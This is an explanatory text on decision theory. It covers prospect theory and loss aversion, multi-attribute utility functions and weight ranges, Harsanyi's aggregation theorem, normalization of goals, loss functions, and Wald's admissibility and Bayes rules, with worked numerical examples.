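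People can choose methodically and still break this condition. Rubinstein and Salant describe a holidaymaker who first crosses out any hotel if another has more stars and a lower price, then chooses among the rest by a more complicated rule. Suppose that hotel B has more stars and a lower price than hotel C. When A, B and C are all available, the holidaymaker crosses out C and picks A. When only A and C are available, they have no reason to cross out C, and they pick it. No utility function fits both choices, but an observer who suspects the method can still infer from them that the holidaymaker crosses out C when B is available. This person pursues their goals in stages instead of putting everything on one scale.

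If utility is pleasure, a higher utility means a better life for the person, and an economist can say that someone chose badly. But this definition leaves out any goal other than pleasure, such as the traveller's wish to spare other people exhaust fumes. If utility instead describes what people choose, it includes every goal that affects their behaviour, and an economist can use it to estimate exchange rates between goals and predict what people will do at new prices. But the economist can't infer from those choices what is good for people or why they chose as they did.

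Rubinstein and Salant give two cases in which that step fails. In the first, an employer receives two job applications in a pile and takes the top one without reading either. An observer would be wrong to assume that the employer picked the better candidate, because the employer chose by position in the pile. In the second, more extreme case, someone consistently acts to minimise their own happiness. Their choices fit a utility function perfectly, but that function ranks outcomes in the opposite order to their desires. Rubinstein and Salant conclude that economists must make assumptions about the mind to discuss well-being. Likewise, anyone who wants to infer an agent's goals from its behaviour must assume something about how the agent sees its options and whether it chooses according to its goals.

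### Prospect theory

In 1979 Kahneman and Tversky proposed prospect theory, which describes choices that do not fit expected utility theory. In prospect theory, people compare gains and losses from a reference point, usually what they have now, rather than the total wealth they could end up with. A loss in this sense is a fall below the reference point, which need not be what a statistician's loss function measures.

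Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, fitted a later version to the choices of 25 graduate students. Using the median estimates, the value of a change of x dollars is

v(x) = x^0.88 for gains, and v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for losses.

The exponent means that each further dollar matters slightly less than the one before. The 2.25 is the coefficient of loss aversion, the tendency for losses to matter more than equal gains. The students typically wanted an even chance of winning $202 before they would accept the same chance of losing $100.

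In the theory, people also use decision weights in place of probabilities. A 5% chance of a gain gets a weight of about 13% and a 95% chance gets about 79%, so people overweight small chances and underweight large ones. The students' median valuations of simple gambles show this pattern. It is one way to explain the Allais choices, in which raising a probability to certainty matters more than an equal increase elsewhere.

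| Gamble | Average result | Equally good sure amount |
|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of winning $100 | +$5 | +$14 |
| 95% chance of winning $100 | +$95 | +$78 |
| 5% chance of losing $100 | −$5 | −$8 |
| 95% chance of losing $100 | −$95 | −$84 |

The students gambled on unlikely gains and avoided risk when a gain was likely. With losses they did the reverse, paying extra to avoid an unlikely loss and gambling when a loss was almost certain. Twenty-two of the 25 students showed all four tendencies.

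The reference point makes the biggest difference to the idea of a single scale. Take again the person who will end up with either $400 or $100, with equal probability. With u = √w, this is as good as $225 for certain, however anyone describes it. Now apply Tversky and Kahneman's median estimates to someone who starts from $400 and may lose $300. A 50% chance of a loss gets a weight of 0.454, so an equally bad sure loss of z dollars satisfies

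z^0.88 = 0.454 × 300^0.88, which gives z ≈ 122.

This person treats the gamble as equal to $278. If they instead think of themselves as having $100 and a chance to win $300, the weight is 0.421 and the sure gain is $112, so they treat the gamble as equal to $212. The possible outcomes and their probabilities are identical, but the two descriptions lead to valuations $66 apart. (Loss aversion plays no part in this gap, because neither description mixes gains with losses.)

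The basic patterns of prospect theory are robust. *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* (2020) repeated the 1979 experiments with 4,098 people in 19 countries, and the results held for 94% of the questions, though some effects were weaker. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean loss aversion coefficient of 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true value lies between 1.820 and 2.102. Two smaller meta-analyses had found lower coefficients, 1.31 for financial lotteries and between 1.49 and 1.73 for choices between consumer brands, according to Healthcare Economist's *Kahneman and Tversky’s Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024).

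A mean close to 2 may still describe the public poorly. Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2024), in *Looming Large or Seeming Small?*, offered people an even chance of winning $10 or losing $12. In a representative sample of 1,000 people in the US, 60% took the bet, compared with 28% of a group of undergraduates. Only 39% of the representative sample preferred an even chance of $15 to a certain $5.90, so a general liking for gambling doesn't explain the difference. Across three representative samples, about half were "loss tolerant", meaning that they gave losses less weight than gains. Most earlier evidence came from students, and some earlier surveys could hardly have detected loss tolerance. One offered people 56 lotteries, none of which lost money on average.

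Decision weights also may not reflect what people want. Imai, Nunnari and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities*, collected 812 estimates of the theory's other parameters. People were clearly too insensitive to differences in probability, but the best predictor of a study's estimates was the method used to ask about risk. Imai and colleagues also cite an experiment by Oprea that found the same insensitivity in problems that were just as complicated but involved no risk. If people overweight a 5% chance because the problem is hard, the weight is a sort of miscalculation and doesn't reflect their goals.

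### Why economists keep expected utility

Economists know all this and still use expected utility widely. Moscati says this is partly because the theory is simple and partly because economists have not agreed on a replacement, and notes that it remains the main model in finance and game theory.

Dekel and Lipman (2009), in *How (Not) to Do Decision Theory*, defend the use of models with false assumptions. Suppose an economist sees someone insure their house, assumes the person cares only about money and dislikes all risk, and correctly predicts that they will also insure their car and boat. If the person also plays poker with friends, the assumptions are false, but this hardly matters for predicting what they insure, and the economist could add the pleasure of the game to the person's utility. Dekel and Lipman accept, however, that a model fails if the false assumption is what produces the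 prediction.

Insurance shows where that limit lies. Most insurance covers unlikely losses, and the students in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment would pay $8 to avoid a 5% chance of losing $100. For such losses, risk aversion and prospect theory both predict that people will pay more than the average loss, so an economist studying fire insurance can use either. Their predictions differ when the loss is likely. The person with u = √w would pay up to $175 to avoid an even chance of losing $300, but the 1992 estimates imply that someone starting from $400 would pay at most $122.

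The case for expected utility as advice does not depend on how well it predicts people's choices. It is strongest when people change their answer only because the description changed. Someone who values a gamble at $278 before a broker rewords it and $212 afterward has reason to think at least one figure is a mistake. A critic could reply that losing $300 hurts more than never having had it, in which case the hurt could count as part of the outcome, like regret in the Allais case.

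## How are several goals combined into one utility function?

The hospital could ask the nurse about each outcome in turn because there were only four. But most goals can be met to many different degrees. An accountant comparing jobs might care about pay and paid leave, and ten levels of each make 100 combinations. Five attributes with ten levels each make 100,000. In *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa explained how to avoid asking about most of these combinations. The agent finds a utility function for each attribute separately, then combines them with a formula. The right formula depends on whether the goals affect each other's value.

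### Adding the goals up

Suppose the jobs pay between $50,000 and $70,000 a year and offer between 10 and 30 days of leave. The simplest formula is a weighted sum:

u = k₁u₁(x₁) + k₂u₂(x₂), or u = Σ kᵢuᵢ(xᵢ) for any number of attributes.

Here x₁ is the pay, and u₁ is the utility of pay alone, which runs from 0 at $50,000 to 1 at $70,000. For leave, x₂ is the number of days, and u₂ runs from 0 at 10 days to 1 at 30. The weights k₁ and k₂, which decision analysts call scaling constants, add up to 1. A job with $70,000 and 30 days of leave therefore has a utility of 1, and a job with $50,000 and 10 days has a utility of 0. The traveller who counted each minute as 30 cents and added the tolls was using a formula of this kind.

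A weighted sum fits the accountant's preferences only if they don't mind how good and bad levels of the different goals are combined, which a coin toss can test.

| Lottery | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Matched | $70,000 and 30 days | $50,000 and 10 days |
| Mixed | $70,000 and 10 days | $50,000 and 30 days |

Both lotteries give a 50% chance of high pay and a 50% chance of long leave. The matched lottery gives the accountant both or neither, while the mixed lottery always gives exactly one. If the accountant likes the two lotteries equally, whatever levels of pay and leave are in the table, then pay and leave are additively independent.

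This condition is enough to prove the formula. Take any job with pay x and leave y. An even chance of that job or the worst job must be as good as an even chance of two other jobs, one with pay x and 10 days, the other with $50,000 and leave y. The worst job has a utility of 0, so

u(x, y) = u(x, 10 days) + u($50,000, y).

One term depends only on pay and the other only on leave, which makes the utility a sum.

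### Goals that interact

An accountant who loves to travel would probably prefer the matched lottery, because money and time off are more useful together, so their utility needs a different formula. *Risk Independence and Multiattributed Utility Functions* (Keeney, 1971) introduced a weaker condition called utility independence. Pay is utility independent of leave if the accountant's preferences between gambles on pay, with leave fixed, don't depend on how much leave there is. For example, if the accountant is indifferent between a certain $60,000 and an even chance of $50,000 or $70,000 with 10 days of leave, they must also be indifferent with 30 days. The condition would fail if long leave let the accountant earn freelance income and so made them more willing to gamble on their salary.

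If leave is also utility independent of pay, the two are mutually utility independent. Only positive affine transformations preserve the ranking of lotteries, so at every level of leave the utility of pay must be u₁ times some positive number plus another number. The same is true of u₂ at every level of pay. These two facts together give

u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + (1 − k₁ − k₂)u₁u₂,

where k₁ is the utility of the best pay with the worst leave, and k₂ is the utility of the worst pay with the best leave. Keeney and Raiffa's multiplicative form expresses the same thing in a way that extends to more attributes:

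1 + Ku = Π(1 + Kkᵢuᵢ).

The Π means that the brackets for all the attributes are multiplied together. The constant K makes the best possible outcome have a utility of 1. If k₁ is 0.5 and k₂ is 0.3, then

1 + K = (1 + 0.5K)(1 + 0.3K) = 1 + 0.8K + 0.15K².

Subtracting 1 and dividing by K leaves 1 = 0.8 + 0.15K, so K = 4/3. Multiplying out the brackets then gives

u = 0.5u₁ + 0.3u₂ + 0.2u₁u₂.

The matched lottery has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. The mixed lottery has 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.4, so the accountant prefers the matched one. Pay and leave are complements for the accountant, because the extra 20 days of leave add 0.3 to utility at the lowest salary and 0.5 at the highest.

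If k₁ and k₂ add up to more than 1, K is negative and the goals are substitutes. Someone who just wants to get to work might feel this way about owning a car and living next to a bus stop, since either is nearly as good as both. With constants of 0.7 and 0.6, the mixed lottery is worth 0.65 and the matched one is still worth 0.5. If the constants add up to 1, the interaction disappears, leaving the weighted sum, which is a special case of the more general forms that Keeney (1971) derived in *Utility Independence and Preferences for Multiattributed Consequences*.

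The accountant's preference for matched outcomes affects their choices only when pay or leave is uncertain. Taking the logarithm of 1 + Ku turns the product into a sum of one term for pay and one for leave, and it keeps the jobs in the same order, so an additive function can rank jobs with known pay and leave in the same way. *Multiattribute Utility Theory*, a set of teaching slides, therefore recommends the additive form when there is little uncertainty, and as a first approximation for complex problems.

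With three or more attributes, the multiplicative form requires every group of attributes to be utility independent of the rest. This is a strong condition, but when it holds, the agent needs to find only ten constants for ten attributes and can calculate K from them. If each attribute is utility independent of the others but some groups are not, the agent may have to find the utility of every combination of best and worst levels. For ten attributes there are 1,022 of these, excluding the all-worst and all-best combinations, whose utilities are already set at 0 and 1.

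### Finding the constants

The accountant can find k₁ with the same kind of question the hospital asked the nurse. If the accountant considers a job with $70,000 and 10 days of leave as good as a 50% chance of the best job and a 50% chance of the worst, k₁ is 0.5.

They could find k₂ in the same way, or without gambles, by asking what salary would improve the worst job as much as an increase in leave to 30 days. Suppose the accountant says $62,000 and u₁ rises in a straight line with salary. A salary of $62,000 is 60% of the way up the pay scale, so k₂ = 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. The answer also gives an exchange rate: for someone in the worst job, 20 more days of leave are worth $12,000, or $600 a day. Since the constants add up to 0.8 rather than 1, the formula has to include an interaction.

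These answers partly depend on how someone asks the questions. Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, studied 336 people choosing between apartments that differed in three attributes. The trade-off questions compared every attribute with either the one the person considered most important or the one they considered least important. The choice of reference attribute significantly affected the weights, although each person's preferences should have stayed the same. Using both reference attributes reduced the bias.

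### Why a weight needs a range

An attribute's weight depends on how far the attribute can vary, so simply asking the accountant how important pay and leave are cannot replace these questions. For example, suppose the additive form holds for a second accountant, who always values a day of leave at $600. Over the original ranges, moving from the worst pay to the best is worth $20,000, and moving from the least leave to the most is worth $12,000. The weights are therefore 20/32 = 0.625 for pay and 12/32 = 0.375 for leave.

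Now suppose that every available job pays between $50,000 and $52,000. The range of pay is only $2,000, so the weights become 0.14 for pay and 0.86 for leave, even though the accountant still values a day of leave at $600. We can't say whether pay is "more important" than leave without specifying how much of each.

If the accountant kept the old weights, they would choose the worse job. One job offers $52,000 and 10 days, and another offers $50,000 and 20 days. The ten extra days are worth $6,000 to them, three times the $2,000 difference in pay. With the old weights of 0.625 and 0.375 applied to the new ranges, the better-paid job scores 0.625 and the other scores 0.19. With the corrected weights, they score 0.14 and 0.43.

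Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, gives a similar example about buying a car. The buyer puts a weight of 0.7 on price and 0.1 each on fuel economy, performance and style. An Accord costs $16,100, a Saturn $16,000 and a Cavalier $15,900. The Accord is the best on everything except price. If the buyer scores the worst car on each attribute 0 and the best 10, the $200 difference between the Accord and the Cavalier becomes a 10-point difference in their price scores. The table shows the total scores with different amounts of correction for this effect.

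| Correction to the weights | Weight on price | Accord | Saturn | Cavalier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 3.0 | 4.1 | **7.0** |
| Partial | 0.51 | 4.9 | 3.5 | **5.1** |
| Full | 0.18 | **8.2** | 2.4 | 1.8 |

The partial correction corresponds to a range sensitivity index of 0.62. The index runs from 0, for people who don't adjust their weights at all, to 1, for people who adjust them fully. In this example, a buyer with an index of 0.62 would still give up a much better car to save $200.

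Many people do worse than that. According to Monat, Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt asked students in the 1970s to weight the attributes of apartments and natural gas plant sites, and found that the ranges barely affected the weights. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, also found that people adjusted too little, and Monat gives their average index as 0.34. Making the ranges more obvious may not help much. Aubert, Lienert and von Helversen (2022), in *Gamified environmental multi-criteria decision analysis*, tried this with a game about wastewater management. Their 174 participants learned about the objectives, but neither the players nor the control group adjusted their weights enough.

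The same thing seems to happen when people spend money. In a laboratory experiment in *Range-Dependent Attribute Weighting in Consumer Choice* (2022), people bought more when price increases widened the range of prices on offer. This fits the surveys, because if someone gives the whole range of prices a roughly constant weight, each dollar matters less as the range grows.

The way people are asked makes a large difference. Monat reports that in a 1995 study by Fischer, the index was 0.12 when people rated importance directly, 0.62 when they compared improvements from worst to best, and between 0.63 and 0.78 when they answered trade-off questions. This suggests asking for exchange rates in ordinary units, such as dollars per day of leave. Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, similarly defines a trade-off as the gain on one objective that makes up for a shortfall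 on another. Monat instead recommends that people keep their importance weights and set the ends of each scale from their own experience, so that the scale doesn't change with the options on offer. Either approach should work if people know what the ends of the scale are. Monat grants that faulty weights often don't change the choice, because the best option is good enough to win anyway.

### Harsanyi's theorem

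So far the weighted sum has been one formula among several, and only suits goals that do not interact. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi gave an argument that might make it compulsory. Harsanyi was writing about how to combine the interests of different people, but *A fungibility theorem*, an online essay, applies the result to the different values of a single agent. Read that way, the theorem has three conditions:

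- Judged by any one goal alone, lotteries rank by expected utility.
- The agent's overall preferences also rank lotteries by expected utility.
- The overall preferences respect unanimity. If two lotteries are equally good by every goal, they are equally good overall. If one is at least as good by every goal and better by some, it is better overall.

If all three hold, the agent's overall utility is a weighted sum of the utilities for its goals, with every weight above zero.

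*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) gives a short proof about sharing fruit between two people, and the proof also works for pay and leave. Here (a, b) is a job whose utility is a judged by pay alone and b judged by leave alone, and U is the overall utility. As before, U(1, 1) is 1 and U(0, 0) is 0.

1. Compare an even chance of (a, b) or (0, 0) with an even chance of (a, 0) or (0, b). Judged by pay alone, both are an even chance of a or 0. Judged by leave alone, both are an even chance of b or 0. By unanimity they are equally good overall, so U(a, b) = U(a, 0) + U(0, b).
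2. Judged by pay alone, a utility of a is as good as a chance a of the best pay and otherwise the worst. If leave stays at its worst throughout, unanimity makes (a, 0) as good overall as a chance a of (1, 0) and otherwise (0, 0). So U(a, 0) = a × U(1, 0), and in the same way U(0, b) = b × U(0, 1).
3. Writing w for U(1, 0) and v for U(0, 1) gives U(a, b) = wa + vb.

The proof assumes that any level of pay can occur with any level of leave. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that mathematicians have proved the theorem without this assumption, but then more than one set of weights may fit. In *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, Nascimento (2025) proves that an overall utility function that only nearly respects unanimity is still close to a weighted sum, and puts a limit on the gap.

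Step 1 repeats the coin-toss test. Under Harsanyi's third condition, anyone who finds two lotteries equally good for pay and equally good for leave must like them equally overall. The matched and mixed lotteries are equally good in both respects, but the accountant who loves to travel prefers one of them, so the accountant appears to break the condition.

The most likely explanation is that the list of goals was incomplete. This accountant also wants to travel, which takes both money and time. The matched lottery is better for travel, so unanimity no longer requires the accountant to be indifferent. If u₁u₂ is the utility of travel, their utility function, 0.5u₁ + 0.3u₂ + 0.2u₁u₂, is a weighted sum of three goals' utilities. But anyone can defend the theorem against a counterexample by inventing another goal, much as a theorist can defend independence by redescribing outcomes, so there should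 be independent evidence for the extra goal, such as the accountant actually wanting to travel.

### Caring about balance

A common objection to Harsanyi's result is that it seems to rule out caring about balance. Many people would rather do moderately well in both their career and their family life than succeed completely at one and fail at the other. But if we score each goal from 0 to 1 and weight them equally, moderate success at both, (0.5, 0.5), and complete success at only one, (1, 0), each have a utility of 0.5, so they count as equally good.

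Part of the reply is that these scores are utilities rather than amounts of success. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk illustrate the difference with two people's well-being. Five units each adds up to the same amount as ten units for one person and none for the other. But if utility is the square root of well-being, five each gives √5 + √5 ≈ 4.5, while ten for one person gives only √10 ≈ 3.2. In the same way, if the first few hours a week with one's family matter most, a sum of utilities already favours a balanced week. *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, an online essay on combining people's values, argues that the wish to add a term for equality comes from intuitions about sharing out goods, which may not apply to utility.

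(The gap between utility and well-being cuts both ways. The economist Amartya Sen used it to argue that Harsanyi had not justified utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome has the largest sum of well-being. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2016) recount that Sen considered the theorems hardly relevant to social ethics.)

Someone might still want balance between the utilities themselves. Suppose a person judges every outcome by whichever goal is doing worse. They can have utilities of (0.4, 0.4) for career and family for certain, or toss a coin between (1, 0) and (0, 1). The toss has an expected utility of 0.5 for each goal, but it always leaves one goal at 0. This person therefore chooses the certain option, even though it gives both goals a lower expected utility.

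This counts against the objection but doesn't refute every form of it. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that some philosophers accept unanimity when outcomes are certain but reject it for gambles. These philosophers could say that the person may reasonably refuse the coin flip, knowing that either result will leave them with a lopsided life. If so, a well-rounded life looks like a third goal, as travel was for the accountant, and the weighted sum can include it.

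Another objection to the independence axiom is based on fairness. If two patients need the only dose of a drug, tossing a coin seems better than just giving it to one of them, even if it doesn't matter which of them gets it. The axiom implies that the toss is no better, and the economist Peter Diamond rejected the axiom for this reason in 1967. The objection applies better to people than to goals such as a career, because it seems to depend on someone who can complain of never having had a chance.

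### Choosing units for the goals

Harsanyi's theorem requires weights but does not determine them, as *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) observes. Each goal's utilities have an arbitrary unit. Multiplying the utilities for leave by 10 and dividing their weight by 10 changes nothing, so a weight has meaning only relative to the unit of the goal's utilities. An agent with clear preferences between whole outcomes can find the weights by answering lottery or trade-off questions, but a council that has never decided how much a view is worth cannot answer them. It could instead choose units by some general rule and give every goal the same weight.

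The choice of rule for setting the units of utility matters a great deal. According to *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026), several well-known methods of combining people's utilities, including one that multiplies them, amount to adding utilities in different units. Two simple rules are to give every goal the same range between its worst and best options, or the same variance, which measures how widely the utilities of all the options are spread around their average.

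Suppose a town has ten possible sites for a library, and building on five of them would block a view of the sea. The cheapest site costs $2 million, the most expensive costs $10 million, and the other eight cost $6 million each. The cheapest site would block the view, but some of the $6 million sites would not. The town wants to save money and keep the view, and it values each dollar saved equally.

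| Rule | Spread of costs | Spread for the view (blocked 0, kept 1) | Implied value of the view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal range | $8 million | 1 | $8 million |
| Equal variance | $1.79 million | 0.5 | $3.6 million |

The spreads in the bottom row are standard deviations, the square roots of the variances. Keeping the view costs $4 million more than taking the cheapest site. The view is worth that extra money with equal ranges, so the town picks a $6 million site, but with equal variances the town picks the cheapest one.

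The rules differ because the sites are split evenly between the two ends of the scale for the view, while most of the costs are in the middle. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord argue that equal ranges give too much influence to goals that divide the options into two groups. They mainly consider someone who is unsure which moral theory is true. In one example, Sophie is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism and 1% confident in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. With equal ranges, telling a lie is as bad under the second theory as forcing ten billion people to live in agony is under the first. Her 1% confidence in the second theory would then stop her from lying to a murderer to save her family. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer equal variances, which they think are the best way to give each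 theory equal influence. They suggest more tentatively that a government could use the same method to weigh people's well-being against the environment.

Under both rules, as in the car buyer example, an option that nobody would choose can affect the choice among the others. If someone adds an eleventh site to the town's list that blocks the view and costs $100 million, nobody will choose it, but it stretches the cost scale so much that the view becomes worth $98 million with equal ranges and about $54 million with equal variances. The town now picks a $6 million site under either rule. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove that any such rule, applied only to the options at hand, can recommend A over B, B over C and C over A in three separate choices. They therefore recommend measuring the spread across all the choices an agent might ever face. This removes the cycles, but they accept that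 an agent will often have little idea what that spread is.

It is also unclear why goals should have equal weight. A town may care more about its budget than its view, or the reverse. If its residents have thought about it and decided that the view is worth $5 million, they don't need either rule and should pay the extra $4 million.

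## What is a loss function, and how does it weigh different errors?

A loss function, written L(θ, a), measures how bad action a is when the state is θ. Suppose a doctor must decide whether to treat a patient who may have an infection. Treating a healthy patient is a false alarm, which causes side effects without any benefit. Leaving an infection untreated is a miss, which the doctor considers nine times as bad. Correct decisions have a loss of zero.

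| | Patient is infected | Patient is healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Treat | 0 | 1 |
| Do not treat | 9 | 0 |

The 9 is an exchange rate between errors, because the doctor would accept up to nine needless treatments to prevent one miss. It also determines how probable an infection must be before the doctor should treat it. If the probability is p, treating has an expected loss of 1 − p and not treating has an expected loss of 9p. Treating is better when

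1 − p < 9p, so p > 1/10.

The doctor should therefore treat a patient who has a 15% chance of being infected, even though that patient is probably healthy. If a miss has a loss of M and a false alarm has a loss of F, the threshold for treatment is F/(F + M). It is 50% if the two errors are equally bad and 1% if a miss is 99 times as bad. Conversely, a doctor who starts treating patients at 20% acts as if a miss were four times as bad as a false alarm, even if they have never compared the two.

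### Choosing an estimate

In many statistical problems, the action is an estimate. For example, the traveller on route B wants to tell a friend how long the trip will take. It lasts 35 minutes with a probability of 75% and 55 minutes otherwise. This table shows the expected loss of three answers under three loss functions. In the last row, each minute of lateness counts nine times as much as a minute of earliness.

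| Loss function | "35 minutes" | "40 minutes" | "55 minutes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 100 | **75** | 300 |
| Absolute error | **5** | 7.5 | 15 |
| Absolute error, lateness × 9 | 45 | 37.5 | **15** |

The traveller's beliefs about traffic are the same in every row, but the best answer changes each time. With squared error, a 20-minute error counts four times as much as a 10-minute one, so the best answer moves some way towards the rare long trip. The expected loss of an estimate d is

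E(θ − d)² = E(θ²) − 2dE(θ) + d².

The slope of this expression in d is 2d − 2E(θ), which is zero when d equals E(θ). The best estimate is therefore the mean, 40 minutes. The expected loss at this estimate is 75, the variance of the travel time.

For the other two rows, let each minute of underestimation cost α and each minute of overestimation cost β. Consider raising the estimate by a small amount. This saves α per minute if the trip turns out longer than the estimate, and costs β per minute if it turns out shorter. Raising the estimate is worthwhile as long as

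α × P(longer) > β × P(shorter).

The gain disappears when the probability of a shorter trip reaches α/(α + β), so the best estimate is the value at that point of the distribution, called a quantile. If α and β are equal, this is the median. If α is nine times β, it is the 90% quantile. The trip takes either 35 or 55 minutes, with a median of 35 and a 90% quantile of 55.

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace derived the result for the median in a 1774 memoir. *Laplace's "Memoire sur la Probabilite des Causes par le Evenemens"* (Gill, 2021) explains that he was asking how to combine three observations of when something happened. One candidate was the instant that the event was equally likely to precede or follow. Another was the instant with the smallest expected error, which Laplace thought astronomers should prefer. He proved that the two were the same. *Laplace's 1774 Memoir on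 Inverse Probability* (Stigler, 1986) calls the memoir arguably the most influential article on mathematical statistics before 1800.

Laplace later compared errors to losses in a game of chance. The German mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss preferred to square the errors, which makes the calculations much easier. In 1887 Edgeworth, the economist who had imagined the hedonimeter, connected their work to utility. The textbook chapter *Decision functions* quotes a passage in which he credits Gauss and Laplace with teaching that someone measuring a quantity should look for the value that "may most advantageously be assigned", given how frequent and serious the errors would be. This value need not be the most probable one.

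Squared error is still a common default. *Statistical Decision Theory*, a chapter of course notes, gives one reason: any smooth, symmetrical loss that curves upwards from zero looks roughly like squared error when the errors are small. But many real losses are not symmetrical. *Decisions, decisions, decisions in an uncertain environment* (2022) discusses forecasts that governments use to order evacuations, and argues that "communities cannot be kept safe 'on average'". Evacuating a town needlessly is a much smaller mistake than leaving people in danger.

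Statisticians face another trade-off when they report a range, which should be short but should also contain the true value. *Statistical Decision Theory* combines the two aims in a loss equal to the length of the range plus a penalty, κ, if the range misses the true value. Suppose the statistician's uncertainty follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1. The usual 95% range is then the best choice only if κ is about 17, so that missing the true value is as bad as making the range 17 standard deviations longer. For a 99% range, κ is about 69. Researchers who report 95% ranges out of habit have probably not considered whether the penalty this implies suits their problem.

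### Wald's general theory

In 1939 the mathematician Abraham Wald began building a general theory of statistics around such losses. He called the loss function a "weight function" because it gives the relative importance of different errors. Giocoli recounts that Wald stressed that neither mathematics nor statistics can determine the function's shape, though errors can often be expressed in money. William Gosset, who published as "Student", had used similar ideas earlier, but Wald seems to have known them only indirectly.

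A decision problem in Wald's theory has four parts: the available actions, the possible states, the loss function and an experiment whose results depend on the state. In *Statistical Decision Functions*, Wald (1950) gives the example of a buyer who inspects a sample from a batch of goods. The actions are to accept or reject the batch, and the state is the share p of items that are defective. If the highest acceptable share is p₀, accepting a worse batch has a loss of c₁(p − p₀), and rejecting a better one has a loss of c₂(p₀ − p). The ratio of c₁ to c₂ is how many times worse it is to accept a bad batch than to reject a good one when both are equally far from p₀.

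In the doctor's problem, the experiment could be a test that gives the right result 80% of the time, whether or not the patient is infected. A decision rule specifies in advance what to do after each result. Its risk function gives its expected loss in each state, averaged over the experiment's possible results.

| Rule | Risk if infected | Risk if healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Never treat | 9 | 0 |
| Treat after a positive result | 1.8 | 0.2 |
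| Treat after a negative result | 7.2 | 0.8 |
| Always treat | 0 | 1 |

For example, a doctor who treats only after positive results misses an infection 20% of the time, and 0.2 × 9 = 1.8.

Treating after a negative result is worse in both states than treating after a positive one. Wald calls a rule admissible if no other rule has risk at least as low in every state and lower in at least one. The backwards rule is therefore inadmissible, but the other three rules are admissible. An inadmissible rule may be harder to recognize in other cases. Suppose someone has nine measurements with normally distributed errors and wants to use either their average or their median to decide whether the true value is below zero. Wald shows that using the average gives lower risk whenever a wrong decision matters, and the same risk when it does not.

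Three rules are admissible, so the doctor needs another way to choose among them. One way is to assign prior probabilities to the states and pick the rule with the lowest average risk, which is called the Bayes rule for that prior. If 20% of similar patients are infected, never treating has an average risk of 0.2 × 9 = 1.8, always treating has 0.8, and following the test has 0.2 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.52. Following the test is the Bayes rule for any prior probability of infection between about 2.7% and 30.8%. Below that range the Bayes rule is never to treat, and above it, always to treat.

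These limits agree with the 10% threshold, because a positive result raises a prior of 2.7% to 10% and a negative result lowers a prior of 30.8% to 10%. *Statistical Decision Theory* proves that choosing the best rule in advance always leads to the same actions as waiting for the data and then minimising expected loss. The doctor therefore only has to compare the available actions once the result is in, rather than whole rules.

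If the doctor has no prior, they can use minimax and choose the rule whose worst-case risk is smallest. The worst cases are 9 for never treating, 1.8 for following the test and 1 for always treating, so minimax favours always treating. The doctor can do better still by randomising. If they treat every patient with a positive result and 8/13 of those with a negative one, the risk is about 0.69 in both states. (Savage later redefined loss as regret, the shortfall from the best action in each state, but this changes nothing here because the best action already has a loss of zero.)

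Wald compared minimax to a game in which Nature chooses the state and the statistician chooses the rule. He thought minimax reasonable when no prior is available, but admitted that we can hardly suppose Nature wants to maximise the risk. Minimax is a cautious choice for a doctor who knows nothing about how common the infection is, but a poor one for a doctor who knows it is rare. If only one patient in a thousand is infected, a doctor using the randomised rule would still treat 69% of the healthy patients.

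### Why a prior works like a set of weights

The randomised rule is also a Bayes rule, for a prior of 4/13, or 30.8%. At that prior, the doctor has no preference between treating and not treating after a negative result, so they lose nothing by randomising. This is an instance of Wald's complete class theorem, which connects admissible rules to priors.

We can see why the theorem holds by plotting each rule as a point, with its risk if the patient is infected on the horizontal axis and its risk if the patient is healthy on the vertical axis. Randomising between two rules can give any point on the straight line between them, so the doctor's options fill a four-sided shape with the four rules at its corners. The origin, where both risks are zero, would be best, but no available rule reaches it.

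The admissible rules lie on the lower-left edge of the shape. This edge runs from (9, 0) for never treating, through (1.8, 0.2) for following the test, to (0, 1) for always treating. From any point on the edge, the doctor can lower one risk only by raising the other.

Now take a prior p for infection. The average risk of a rule is

p × (risk if infected) + (1 − p) × (risk if healthy).

Points with the same average risk lie on a straight line whose slope depends on p. Sliding the line towards the origin lowers the average risk, and the last point of the shape it touches is the Bayes rule for p. As p increases from 0 to 1, the line tilts and the point of contact moves along the edge from "never treat" to "always treat". It reaches every point on the edge because the shape has no dents.

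Conversely, a rule that is Bayes for a prior giving every state a positive probability must be admissible, since any rule that was at least as good in every state and better in one would have a lower average risk. With more than two states, the graph has more dimensions and a flat surface replaces the line. *Statistical Decision Theory* gives the result for problems with finitely many states and possible observations, where a rule is admissible exactly when it is Bayes for some such prior.

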